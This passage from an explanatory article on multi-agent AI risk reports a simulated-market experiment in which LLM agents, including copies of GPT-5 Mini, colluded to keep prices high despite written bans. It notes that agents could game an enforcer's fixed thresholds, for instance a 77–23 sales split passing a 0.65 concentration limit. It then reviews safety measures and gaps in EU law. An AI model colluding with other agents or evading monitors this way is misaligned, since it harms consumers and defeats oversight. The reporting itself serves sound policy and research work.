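| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference on average, and collusion between two copies of GPT-5 Mini was worse with the ban than without it. Review had also failed to eliminate the ethics gap in the simulated consultancies, so instructions and checks without consequences have now worked poorly in two quite different experiments. Monitoring and penalties reduced the average grade for all three models and all three mixed pairs. Using different models did not reliably prevent collusion.

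The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. No run received a grade of 0, so every run still showed some sign of collusion. The agents under this system also received a notice each round about their status and how to improve it, so part of the effect may have come from regular feedback rather than the fines.

A bigger problem is that the program penalised much the same signs of collusion that the researchers used to grade the runs. An agent that learned to avoid those signs would get a better grade even if it found another way to keep prices high. For example, the rules measured how concentrated sales of a product were by adding the squares of the companies' market shares. A company couldn't get relief from a fine while this figure was above 0.65, but a 77–23 split gives

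$$0.77^2+0.23^2\approx0.646$$

which is just low enough. Total profits fell by about 16% compared with the market without rules, which suggests a real change, although the fines may account for some of that.

The researchers chose the penalties after trying several versions, then collected new runs for the final comparison. That was sensible, but they were still testing their own system in the market they had designed it for. They acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds, and recommend tests with more companies and with direct communication between those companies.

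The experiment also gave the enforcer powers that are rare outside a federation. The enforcer could see every sale, and it could fine or suspend either company. Nobody had those powers over the German petrol stations. The results are encouraging for a marketplace that can set conditions for entry, but they don't help much in an open environment, where an agent could refuse to pay a fine or could return under a new name.

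*Agent Bazaar* (2026) also uses a simulated market, but changes the agents instead of adding an enforcer. It reports that agents designed for stable markets and human welfare restored balance after two kinds of failure. In a real market, owners would have to choose such agents voluntarily. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safer agents could lose business if their checks made them slower or more expensive, and suggest safety certificates that would let them charge more.

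### Measures with and without evidence

Tomašev and colleagues say that many of the measures they propose are not fully developed. The table separates the measures with some practical evidence from those that are still mostly ideas.

| Measure | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic halts | Years of use on stock exchanges | A way to halt agents across many platforms |
| Limits on where data can go | Tests on individual agents | Tests in large networks |
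| Monitoring with penalties | Simulated markets with two companies | More companies and deliberate evasion |
| Identity tied to a legal owner | Technical standards and some payment services | An issuer that most people trust |
| Monitoring for joint capability | None from a real agent market | A tested method and someone to run it |
| Deposits and taxes on harmful activity | Similar tools in human markets | Trials with agents |

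Some of the gaps are organisational. Reid and colleagues compare agent identity with website security, where a free service called Let's Encrypt made certificates easy to obtain and nearly universal. No equivalent exists for agents. An agent's identity is also hard to withdraw, because there may be no way to tell everyone who might check it. Identities that expire quickly would help, but they are awkward for agents that run for months.

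Halting agents across several companies would be harder still. Engineers know how to pause one platform, but Reid and colleagues point out that no organisation has brought the operators together to agree on a common procedure. An operator that stopped everyone's agents might also be liable for the interruption, which could make it hesitate in an emergency.

### Who is responsible under European law

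The EU's AI Act mainly regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is, roughly, a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose model is roughly what researchers call a foundation model. The Act has no separate category for a network of systems that belong to different companies.

Some networks still fit the definition of a system. If a company combines several suppliers' agents into one product and sells it under its own name, it is normally the provider of that product and bears the main legal responsibility for it. The same can apply if it builds the product for its own use. So the company that assembled the chatbot and booking agent could be the provider of the combined system. Few of the Act's duties would apply, though, because most concern high-risk uses such as hiring or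 credit scoring, and booking travel isn't normally one of them.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires technical documents to explain how the system interacts with other AI systems. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor those interactions where relevant. Component suppliers must agree in writing to give the provider the information and help it needs. That requirement doesn't cover most free and open-source tools, which could leave a gap in networks that rely on them.

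If companies simply connect their agents through a protocol, the network as a whole may have no provider. For example, a hotel is responsible for its agent and a travel company for its own. Nobody has a clear duty to assess what a thousand such agents do together, unless a marketplace takes on the job or a regulator finds another legal basis.

The rules for general-purpose models have a similar limit. The Act presumes that a model could pose systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Fifty models trained with $10^{24}$ operations each would together use five times the threshold, but none would reach it alone. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, but it would still judge models one at a time. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a model provider itself only if the change uses more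 than a third of the original training compute. Connecting unmodified models involves no training. However, the voluntary code of practice for these models lists collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Someone hurt by a network might therefore get compensation without proving how much each company contributed, but they would still have to show that at least one product was defective. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a driver who had paid a few cents too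 much for petrol couldn't claim under it.
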